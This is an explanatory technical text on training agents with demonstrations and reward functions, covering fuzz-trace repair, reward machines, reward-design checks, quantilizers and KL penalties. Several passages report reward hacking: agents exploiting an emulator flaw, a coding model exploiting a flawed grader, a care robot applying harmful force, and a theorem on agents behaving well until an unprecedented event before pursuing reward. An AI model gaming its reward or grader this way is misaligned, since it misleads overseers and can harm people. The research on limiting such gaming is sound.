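The weight $\lambda_2$ determines how easily the agent can depart from the demonstration. In the garden's start cell, the owner went up, which is worth 14 points if the robot acts well afterwards, while going right is worth 16. Suppose the robot has equal numbers of examples of both moves, a margin of 0.8 and a squared one-step loss. Ignoring the other two loss terms, its estimates settle at 14.5 for up and 15.5 for right when $\lambda_2 = 1$, so it takes the shorter route. When $\lambda_2 = 3$, they settle at 15.4 for up and 14.6 for right, so it copies the owner.

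This freedom allows the agent to surpass its demonstrator. Hester and colleagues' agent outscored the best demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games.

### Training, testing and repairing

Tappler and colleagues use this algorithm with successful fuzz traces as the demonstrations, so no human has to play the game. They trained agents on the first four levels of Super Mario Bros. and compared them with agents trained without demonstrations. The agents without demonstrations got as many training attempts as the others used for fuzzing and training combined.

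The demonstrations made little difference on levels 1 and 4. On levels 2 and 3, which require tight manoeuvres around pits and obstacles, the agents without demonstrations hardly progressed, while those with demonstrations learned to play well. One of the researchers also recorded 50 successful runs of each level by hand. Agents trained on these did slightly better on levels 1, 2 and 4 and learned faster on level 3, but their progress was less steady.

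The researchers also used fuzz traces to repair agents that had trained for 15,000 attempts without demonstrations. The repair has four steps:

1. Test the agent from the boundary states, replacing 1% of its actions with random ones, and note where it fails.
2. Collect the parts of the fuzz traces that pass close to those states.
3. Run the agent to record its ordinary behaviour, then train it on a mixture of both sets, raising the share of repair examples gradually from zero to half.
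4. Let it train for another 5,000 attempts, then test it again and repeat if necessary.

The gradual mixture is meant to correct the dangerous decisions without disrupting the rest of the policy. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the same agent in the ordinary way for 15,000 more attempts.

On level 3, the first repair brought test failures close to zero, but the agents still earned little reward because they kept dying at a point that the tests didn't cover. The researchers added fuzz traces from around that point and increased the weight of the margin loss. After a second repair, the agents earned more reward than those trained with demonstrations from the beginning, and failures stayed low. Ordinary training improved neither reward nor safety.

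On level 4, the first repair made the agents less safe overall. It fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere. The second repair fixed most of the new failures, though three of the five repaired agents still failed the same test. Additional ordinary training also made the agents less safe on this level.

In a grid with three rooms and lava, repair reduced the share of failed tests from a reported 16% to 0.62%. The 16% may be a misprint, because the paper's chart of the same results only goes up to 3%. The unrepaired agent had never learned to complete this task reliably, so part of the improvement may come from learning the task itself.

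These results are good evidence that targeted examples can fix known failures more efficiently than general practice. They are weaker evidence that the repaired agents are safe, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the repair examples and to measure success. The first repair on level 3 also shows that a low failure rate can be misleading.

### Restarting along a demonstration

A demonstration can help even if the agent never copies its actions. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen used one human run as a source of starting points for the agent. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game that requires long sequences of correct moves between rewards, so an agent that explores at random rarely earns any.

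The agent began each attempt from a saved state near the end of the demonstration. Once it matched the demonstrator's score from there in at least 20% of attempts, the starting point moved a little earlier. This repeated until the agent was starting from the beginning of the demonstration.

Starting an agent near the end of a demonstration and working backwards can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. If a task requires 20 correct moves in a row, with four choices each time, random exploration from the start succeeds about once in $4^{20}$ (1.1 trillion) attempts. An agent that starts one move from the end needs about four attempts to find the right move. If it remembers each move it learns, working backwards through all 20 moves takes about 80 attempts.

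The agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration. It collected more diamonds than the human player and exploited a flaw in the emulator that made a key reappear. The demonstration did not reveal that flaw, and training only for imitation would not have rewarded the agent for finding it.

The same freedom to depart from the demonstrated behaviour without penalty would be a problem in the garden. If the reward function ignored the flowers, a robot trained backwards along the slow trace could still learn to drive across them.

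Restarts also require an environment that can return to a saved state, which is easy for a game but usually impossible for a physical robot. Go-Explore, a later method for difficult games, found successful runs by search and then trained agents by starting them at progressively earlier points in those runs.

### Training language models from expert answers

The standard way to train a language model on expert answers is supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the expert's preceding text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Since late 2025, several methods have used reinforcement learning to give it that practice.

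*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, which trains a critic to tell expert answers from the model's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which learns to score the reasoning as well. *Search-P1* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for following a reference plan when it searches for information.

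The table shows the percentage of questions each trained model answered correctly. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains varied mathematics problems, GSM8K contains school arithmetic, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The models in the last column were trained with a reward for correct answers, without a learned critic or reference plan.

| Method | Task and model | Fine-tuning | New method | Reward for correct answers |
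|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO | DeepMath, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| R-AIRL, final token | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| R-AIRL, final token | MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Search-P1 | Seven sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | 47.3 | 39.6 |

RARO and R-AIRL replace the answer checker and do worse than it in every row. Search-P1 keeps the reward for correct answers and adds to it.

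In RARO, a critic receives a question with one expert answer and one answer from the model, and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 point for being right and 0.55 for a tie, so it should pick an answer only when that answer is more than 55% likely to be the expert's. The model earns 1 point if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The same network plays both roles.

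The critic does not receive the model's reasoning, so the model can reach its answer in any way. On Countdown, the model learned to try a combination, reject it and try another, although its training examples contained only finished answers. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% with twice as much space to reason, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%.

Part of this advantage comes from reasoning before answering, which the fine-tuned model had not learned to do. On DeepMath, fine-tuning on explanations that the original model had written for the expert answers raised accuracy from 42.3% to 48.6%, still well below RARO's 57.5%. On Countdown, the same approach reached only 12.5%.

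RARO is most useful where no program can check the answer. Cai and colleagues trained a model on published poems, and GPT-5 preferred its poems to the originals in 25% of comparisons, versus 5.9% for a fine-tuned model. But a model rewarded for fooling a critic may learn tricks instead of skill. Without a store of old answers to keep exposing the critic to earlier tricks, the model cycled through them, and a small model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

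In **R-AIRL**, Fanconi and colleagues use expert reasoning as well as expert answers. They train a critic to score reasoning at every token, every 15 tokens or only at the end. A critic trained only to tell expert text from the model's could rely on differences in style, so they count the model's reasoning as good whenever it reaches the expert's final answer. The bad examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K was 56% with the rule about matching answers and 31% without it.

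They tested three models on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and a set of medical questions. Scoring only the final token beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but the gains were large only on GSM8K. The other four gains were under 2 points, within the margin of error. Scoring every token was less stable. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 38.4%.

The model can reason differently from the expert, but its final answer has to match the expert's. This requirement suits arithmetic, but it would penalise a good alternative answer to an open question. It also weakens the claim that the method works without a verifier, because comparing answers with a reliable expert's is already a way of checking them. Models rewarded directly for correct answers did better in all nine combinations.

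Unlike an answer checker, the critic can estimate where the reasoning went wrong. When the researchers planted one error in a correct GSM8K solution, the largest drop in the critic's score fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the planted errors resembled those in the critic's training data, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

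**Search-P1.** A stronger language model first answers each training question several times. The reference plan lists the essential steps from its successful runs. If the plan has $m$ steps and the trained model covers $c$ of them in $a$ actions, its score is

$$\frac{c}{m}\times\frac{c}{a}.$$

The order doesn't matter. The second fraction discourages unnecessary searches, though the paper's pseudocode omits it. The model also writes its own plan and receives a similar score for carrying it out, multiplied by a rating of the plan's quality. The path reward is the higher of the two scores.

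Suppose the reference plan has three steps. A run that covers all three in four searches scores 3/3 × 3/4 = 0.75. Another run finds the answer in two searches but covers only one reference step, so it scores 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.17. If those two searches completed the run's own plan and the judge rated that plan 1, the run scores 1 under the other measure. The model can therefore depart from the reference plan without losing reward, as long as the judge, another language model, rates its alternative highly.

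Search-P1's average accuracy fell from 47.3% to 42.0% without the reference plan and to 44.2% without the model's own plan. HiPRAG, another method that rewards individual steps, averaged 42.9% but beat Search-P1 on one of the seven datasets.

Xia and colleagues gave the path 30% of the total weight, the answer 60%, and correct formatting the remaining 10%. The answer's share includes partial credit for wrong answers, so the model can learn from failed attempts. When they gave the path too much weight, the model's path scores improved but its accuracy fell.

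## What traces and reward functions can each express

Several methods in the previous section train an agent with both demonstrations and a reward function. One reason to combine them is that each can express things the other can't.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to an expression in a language. Its form is a set of numbers, and its meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. Such a language is limited if it cannot express some preferences.

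### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues looked for such gaps in the three kinds of task mentioned in the first section:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have a higher expected return from the start state than every policy outside it.
- **An ordering of policies.** Someone might call some policies excellent, some adequate and some terrible, and leave others unranked.
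- **An ordering of traces.** This can include details of how the agent reaches the goal. For example, the best traces might finish in under 30 steps, and the next best might get halfway in under 20.

A standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. It can make any single policy the best one if that policy always takes the same action in the same state, because the designer can reward that action and penalise the others. Problems can arise when several policies are acceptable.

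### Turning the same way twice

Abel and colleagues give the example of an instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid. Always going left or always going up is acceptable, but mixing directions isn't. They show that no standard reward function ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others.

A smaller case shows why. A robot turns left or right at one junction, reaches the same second junction either way, and turns again. Its owner only wants the two turns to match. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ the discounted rewards at the second.

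| Turns | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | $L_1 + L_2$ | yes |
| Right, right | $R_1 + R_2$ | yes |
| Left, right | $L_1 + R_2$ | no |
| Right, left | $R_1 + L_2$ | no |

The two acceptable returns add up to $L_1 + L_2 + R_1 + R_2$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable runs had higher returns than both unacceptable runs, their total would be larger. No choice of rewards or discount factor can make it larger, because the reward for the second turn can't depend on the first.

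Whether a reward function can express which runs are acceptable sometimes depends on whether those runs must earn equal returns. Suppose the owner accepts anything except two right turns. Any rewards that give the three acceptable runs the same return also give it to the unacceptable one. But if the acceptable runs only have to earn more than the unacceptable one, a point for each left turn is enough, since the acceptable runs then earn 2, 1 and 1, and two right turns earn 0.

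Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share of such sets was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Inexpressible tasks therefore occur beyond a few contrived examples, although a random set of policies is a poor model of what people want. When the environment is known, their algorithms can find a suitable reward function or prove that none exists.

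### Leaving the same cell in two directions

Suppose the owner tests the delivery robot's wheels by driving one lap of the four cells in the bottom left corner before delivering the parcel. The robot goes up from the start cell the first time and right the second time. A trace can record this route, but no standard reward function makes it better than every alternative.

Let $D$ be the return from delivering straight away, and let each lap add $\ell$ points. Without discounting, the robot earns $D$ with no laps, $D + \ell$ with one and $D + 2\ell$ with two. One lap beats none only if $\ell$ is positive, but then two laps beat one. Discounting doesn't make one lap uniquely best either, because under any such reward function, some policy that always behaves the same way in the same state achieves the highest expected return, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian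 Rewards*.

An agent may be unable to learn the recorded behaviour. If a cloned agent receives only its current cell as input, the recording gives it two conflicting actions for the start cell.

### Adding memory

Adding memory to the state solves both problems. At the second junction, the state could include the direction of the first turn, and the robot could earn a point for turning the same way. For the wheel test, a counter could track how many of the lap's four moves the robot has completed, and the robot could earn points only the first time the counter reaches four.

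*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that if someone's preferences satisfy four standard conditions of rationality, one can assign a utility to every history of observations and actions. The agent's reward at each step is then the change in utility. This works whenever those conditions hold, but it may require remembering the entire history.

A reward function without that memory needs a fifth condition, which is roughly that earlier steps must not change which of two continuations is better. The matching-turns task breaks this condition because the better turn is the one that matches the earlier turn.

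A common compromise is a reward machine, which *RM-VLM* (2026) describes as a finite-state machine that serves as external memory. The agent tracks the machine's state as well as the environment's. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot doing laundry. The robot earns its reward only after it collects an access card, takes a basket of clothes to a washing machine, and returns the card and basket. It loses points for running the washing machine empty. The reward therefore depends on what the robot has already collected.

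The counter makes the learning problem larger. With 18 cells and five counter values, the garden has up to 90 combined states. An algorithm that treats these states as unrelated has to learn five times how the robot moves from each cell. Bourel and colleagues' algorithm shares this knowledge between memory states. In a continuing task of this size, with two relevant events per memory state, their upper limit on the reward lost during learning is about a fifth of the limit for the simpler approach, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

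Someone also has to design a reward machine's memory. *FORM* (2025) notes that learning the machine automatically soon becomes infeasible as the number of states and observable events grows. A machine with finitely many states can't count without limit, so it can't check whether a robot has collected as many empty crates as it delivered when the number of crates has no upper limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes a more powerful kind of reward machine for such tasks.

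A reward function can also express caution if the agent remembers its points so far. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. The designer can capture this preference by rewarding the agent for increases in the square root of its total points, which makes the certain 5 points worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no standard reward function can convert returns into a risk-averse utility of this kind across all possible traces.

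Some instructions are hard to express as rewards even with a perfect memory of what the robot has done. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which concerns what the robot could do, not what it has done. A designer with a map can penalise every state that has no way back, but those penalties may be wrong in a different environment. A trace can't express the instruction either, because a robot that returns to the start shows only that it could return along that route, not that its owner wants it always to be able to return.

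### What one trace leaves out

The slow trace doesn't show how bad the alternatives are, so an agent that fails to reproduce it perfectly can't learn from it which mistakes to avoid first.

A trace also doesn't show how much risk is worth taking to save time. Suppose an icy shortcut beside the pond would save two moves compared with the slow trace. It returns 14 if it works and −55 if the robot slides in. The slow route returns 12, so the shortcut is better on average only if the chance $p$ of sliding in satisfies

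$$14(1-p) - 55p > 12,$$

which means that $p$ must be below about 2.9%. The owner's single safe run is consistent with many other thresholds. A recording of the shortcut wouldn't settle the matter either, because a successful run doesn't reveal how likely it was to fail.

If somebody then leaves a wheelbarrow on row 3, the robot can no longer follow the slow trace. It could use row 2, cross the flowers or give up. The reward function ranks these choices, but the trace doesn't. The robot could infer a reward function from the trace, but many would fit, and they might rank the choices differently.

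A written reward function assigns a reward in every situation, but that reward may not be appropriate. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers usually have particular training situations in mind, and that the same rewards can cause unwanted behaviour elsewhere, such as on a new type of terrain. They propose that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in those training situations, and act cautiously in unfamiliar ones. Abel and colleagues show theoretically that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single one that works in all of them.

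### How written reward functions go wrong

Even in a familiar environment, people find it hard to choose the numbers in a reward function. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on autonomous driving and learned how eight of the teams had designed their reward functions. All eight started with a weighted sum and revised it by trial and error until the trained agent behaved satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so readers of the other nine couldn't check the design properly.

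*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) names three recurring problems: redundant reward terms, rewards that an agent can collect without doing the task as intended, and weights that don't match people's preferences. A reward function may also only loosely track a separate concern, such as safety in the Mario experiments.

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. They write a reward function as code, train an agent with it, examine the results and revise the code. Their reward functions typically produce much higher benchmark scores than those written by people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how well the agents had completed their tasks and how natural they looked.

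Ratings of task completion correlated well with benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but much less for robots that assist patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reward under the benchmark's reward function, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

Two raters from the research team are a small panel with a stake in the results, but other evidence doesn't depend on their judgment. The researchers scripted one humanoid to hop backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

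### Checking a reward function against ranked traces

People who struggle to choose weights may still know which of two runs they prefer. CARD, one of the automated methods in that benchmark, uses such comparisons to screen reward functions before training an agent, checking whether each function ranks successful traces above failed ones.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures agreement with a more detailed ranking. A person compares pairs of traces, and the tester compares the same pairs by return. If the two agree on $P$ pairs and disagree on $Q$, the coefficient is

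$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}},$$

where $X$ counts the pairs that tie only by return and $Y$ those that tie only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Without ties, the formula simplifies to $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$.

In the driving example from the first section, the returns were 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, and a driver who crashed one time in ten averaged 4. Most people would rather stay parked than take that risk. The four options form six pairs, and these people's ranking differs from the reward function's only on the pair of staying parked and risking a crash. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Setting the return for a crash below −90 would correct the ranking and raise the coefficient to 1.

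The coefficient weights all disagreements equally, however serious they are. Suppose a safe trip returned −1, perhaps because the designer penalized fuel use and forgot to reward arriving. Staying parked would then rank above driving safely, again giving one disagreement and a coefficient of 0.67. But a car trained with these rewards would never leave, while a car trained with the original ones would still drive safely if it could.

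The same calculation applies to the garden example. Suppose the owner likes the route along row 2 best, then the slow trace, then the run across the flowers, and the run into the pond least.

| Flower penalty | Row 2 | Slow trace | Across the flowers | Pond | Disagreements | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12 | 16 | −55 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 13 | −55 | 1 of 6 | 0.67 |
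| 5 | 14 | 12 | 11 | −55 | none | 1 |

The tester gets this result without training a robot or knowing the right penalty. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the result, and neither does potential-based shaping if the traces share a starting point. But the traces must be varied enough to expose mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues collected their traces from agents partly trained with different reward functions. In a small test environment, the coefficients from 12 traces closely matched those from 1,200.

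### Does the coefficient help people?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a small game in which an agent must find food and water, and can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw 12 ranked traces and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient, and to 1.83 when the chart was added.

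The conditions favoured the coefficient because the rankings came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the trained agents, so they reliably reflected the right answer. A real expert's ranking might contain mistakes and would take time to produce.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave participants a harder task in a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences, and could check the return of each run under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six participants' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, versus 20% for the other five. Those six also reported a 30% lower workload.

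The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The average and standard error for the group without the coefficient imply that one participant's agents landed nearly every time and the other four participants' agents almost never did. A second successful participant would have doubled that group's average.

Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 times without it. The researchers therefore used a smoothed version of the coefficient to learn the weights automatically from 148 ranked pairs. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual way of learning from preferences, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Agents trained with the game's own reward function landed on the pad 100% of the time.

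The results were clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where lap times supplied the preferences. The smoothed coefficient led to an average lap of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 for the usual method and 276.0 for the default reward function. The researchers explain that the usual method kept adjusting its reward function to correct pairs that the function couldn't fit, while the smoothed coefficient gave those pairs little weight.

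Comparisons seem to help language models specify rewards too. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a model to write reward functions for pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and traffic control. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward function, the functions it wrote often agreed with the true one no better than those it wrote without a description. They then gave a model the same description and asked it to compare pairs of imagined outcomes. Reward functions learned from these comparisons agreed better with the true one in nearly every case. For one of the two insulin goals, the agreement coefficient rose from 0.21 to 0.84.

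### Why the check needs more than one trace

A single reference trace contains no pairs, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The reward function assigns the slow trace a return of 12, but the trace doesn't show whether 12 is too high or too low relative to other runs.

A single ranked alternative can reveal a mistake in a reward function, but only if the reward function ranks that pair differently from the owner. If the owner prefers the slow trace to the run into the pond, all three flower penalties in the table match that preference and score 1. If the alternative is instead the run across the flowers, and the owner still prefers the slow trace, penalties of 0 and 3 score −1 and only the penalty of 5 scores 1.

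A tester could create ranked pairs by assuming that every other run is worse than the reference trace. In the garden, the owner prefers the route along row 2 to the slow reference trace, but this assumption would count that ranking as a mistake. Fuzzing can supply plenty of alternative runs, but its fitness score depends partly on the reward function under test, so a person still has to compare them.

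## Keeping a reward-maximising agent close to demonstrated behaviour

Ranked traces reveal a mistake in a reward function only if somebody compares the right runs. An undetected mistake does the most damage when the agent is free to do anything that earns reward. Several methods use demonstrations to limit that freedom while still letting the agent earn more reward than the demonstrator.

### Choosing among the best demonstrated runs

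Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks demonstrated behaviour by reward and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the demonstrator, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks only the demonstrator's highest-scoring behaviour.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the demonstrator produces run $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer keeps a part of $D$ with total probability $q$ and scales it up to 1, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that the reward function overlooks in run $a$, then

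$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times the demonstrator's. The bound holds no matter how wrong the reward function is, because its derivation doesn't use the rewards.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot takes row 2 in 60% of runs, the slow route in 35%, and the route across the flowers in the 5% of runs that are late. The reward function has no term for the flowers, but the owner would gladly give up 5 points to save them.

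| $q$ | Runs across the flowers | Reward | Overlooked harm | Reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13.40 | 0.25 | 13.15 |
| 0.65 | 8% | 14.15 | 0.38 | 13.77 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 15.00 | 2.50 | 12.50 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 16.00 | 5.00 | 11.00 |

At $q = 0.1$ the harm is exactly ten times the owner's, and the robot does worse than if it had imitated the owner. The best setting drops the slow runs and keeps all the others. *When to use quantilization* explains that a quantilizer beats imitation when some fairly common behaviour is much better than average. Here, that behaviour is the route along row 2. But the owner can't use the reward function to find the best $q$, because it gives the highest score to $q = 0.05$.

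### When the bound is too weak to help

If the demonstrator does something harmful in 10% of runs, a 0.1-quantilizer may do it every time. Rare disasters are also a problem. If the demonstrator causes 10,000 points of damage once in 1,000 runs, that averages 10 points per run, so the bound allows the quantilizer to average 100 points of damage per run, five times what a delivery earns.

The same inequality limits success. If a person solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer solves it at most once in 100. Reliable success would require a $q$ of about 0.001, which also allows up to a thousand times the harm the person would cause.

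Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes ten separate decisions at $q = 0.1$ can be $10^{10}$ times as likely as the demonstrator to take a particular sequence of actions. Quantilizing the whole run at once avoids this.

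*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that quantilization's guarantee also depends on the overlooked effects being mostly harmful. If they can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, a demonstrator whose overlooked effects average zero could cause great harm in half of the runs and great benefit in the rest. A quantilizer could select the harmful half, so only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the overlooked effects can be arbitrarily good but only limitedly bad, either imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee.

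Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, for example, the agent earned points for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly. The quantilizers cloned the highest-scoring human runs, of which there were 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. They outperformed the reward-maximising agents in all three games. They clearly beat imitation in Hopper, with $q = 0.01$, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

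Only Video Pinball met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey notes that the agents learn from a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour rather than the full distribution, and that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer. A small $q$ makes both problems worse, because the best 1% of the Hopper recordings is only about 38 runs.

### A penalty for diverging from a reference policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually start with a model that has learned to predict human text, and keep a copy as a reference policy $\pi_0$. They then train the model to maximise

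$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy ever does something that the reference policy never does. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy under this objective is

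$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy is the owner's mixture of routes, a robot trained with $\beta = 2$ crosses the flowers in about 16% of runs, and one trained with $\beta = 0.5$ does so in about 82%. Unlike a quantilizer, the trained policy has no fixed cap on how much more often it can take an action than the reference policy does, so a large enough error in the reward can make even a very rare action common.

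*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that the penalty doesn't solve the problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not extremely rare. For example, a reference policy might produce a worthless answer that scores 10,000 points once in 100 million attempts. A model that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise answers as the reference policy does, gains about 100 points on average at a divergence of only 0.13 nats.

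A stronger penalty can also block the improvement that training is meant to produce. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes coding models that learned to exploit a flawed grader. Without a penalty, the exploit rate reached 49.8% under one system prompt. Raising the weight of the usual KL penalty suppressed the exploits, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. A variant of the penalty suppressed the exploits and kept the accuracy gains by penalising outputs that the original model's default persona rarely produces.

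Instead of training the model, developers can also draw $n$ answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. This best-of-$n$ method makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy, the same cap as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds its divergence at $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats for ten answers. A larger $n$ raises the chance of finding a rare answer that gets a higher score than it deserves.

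In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answers has at most one turning point as the number of sampled answers, $n$, increases. In the troublesome case, quality rises and then falls while the score keeps improving. They propose favouring high-scoring answers without always picking the top one. Finding how strongly to favour them requires some true quality scores to compare with the flawed ones.

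The benefit may be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robots that chose among 75 candidate actions. The better settings raised safe task completion from 43.8% by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very gentle selection lost most of that gain. No setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every kind of scoring error.

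### When the reference policy is only an imitation

A language model's reference policy is a learned imitation of people, so an agent can stay close to the policy without staying close to what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference can be large.

Suppose an owner never drives into the pond, but an imitator gives this move a 1% chance because the recordings don't rule it out. The owner's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. A robot that enters the pond 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the owner. A robot that enters the pond every time diverges from the imitator by only 4.6 nats.

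Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that might have produced the demonstrator's actions, giving shorter programs more weight. Each program has a counterpart that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues reward. Recordings made before the event fit both programs equally well. If the switch takes 10 extra bits of code, the switching programs have about a thousandth of the imitator's total weight. The agent can therefore wait for the event and pursue reward from then on, while diverging from the imitator by only about 7 nats over its lifetime.

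More recordings hardly help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

In one experiment, an agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. The agent had a fixed budget for diverging from that policy in each 256-token conversation, rather than a penalty for diverging.

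With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and the agent's silence left room for many student replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 rated Mixtral's own teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

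With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, which is a plausible guess. The experiment shows that a limit that looks tight for each token can allow a drastic change over a conversation. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent even more of the time. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, since Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and the silence didn't follow an unprecedented event.

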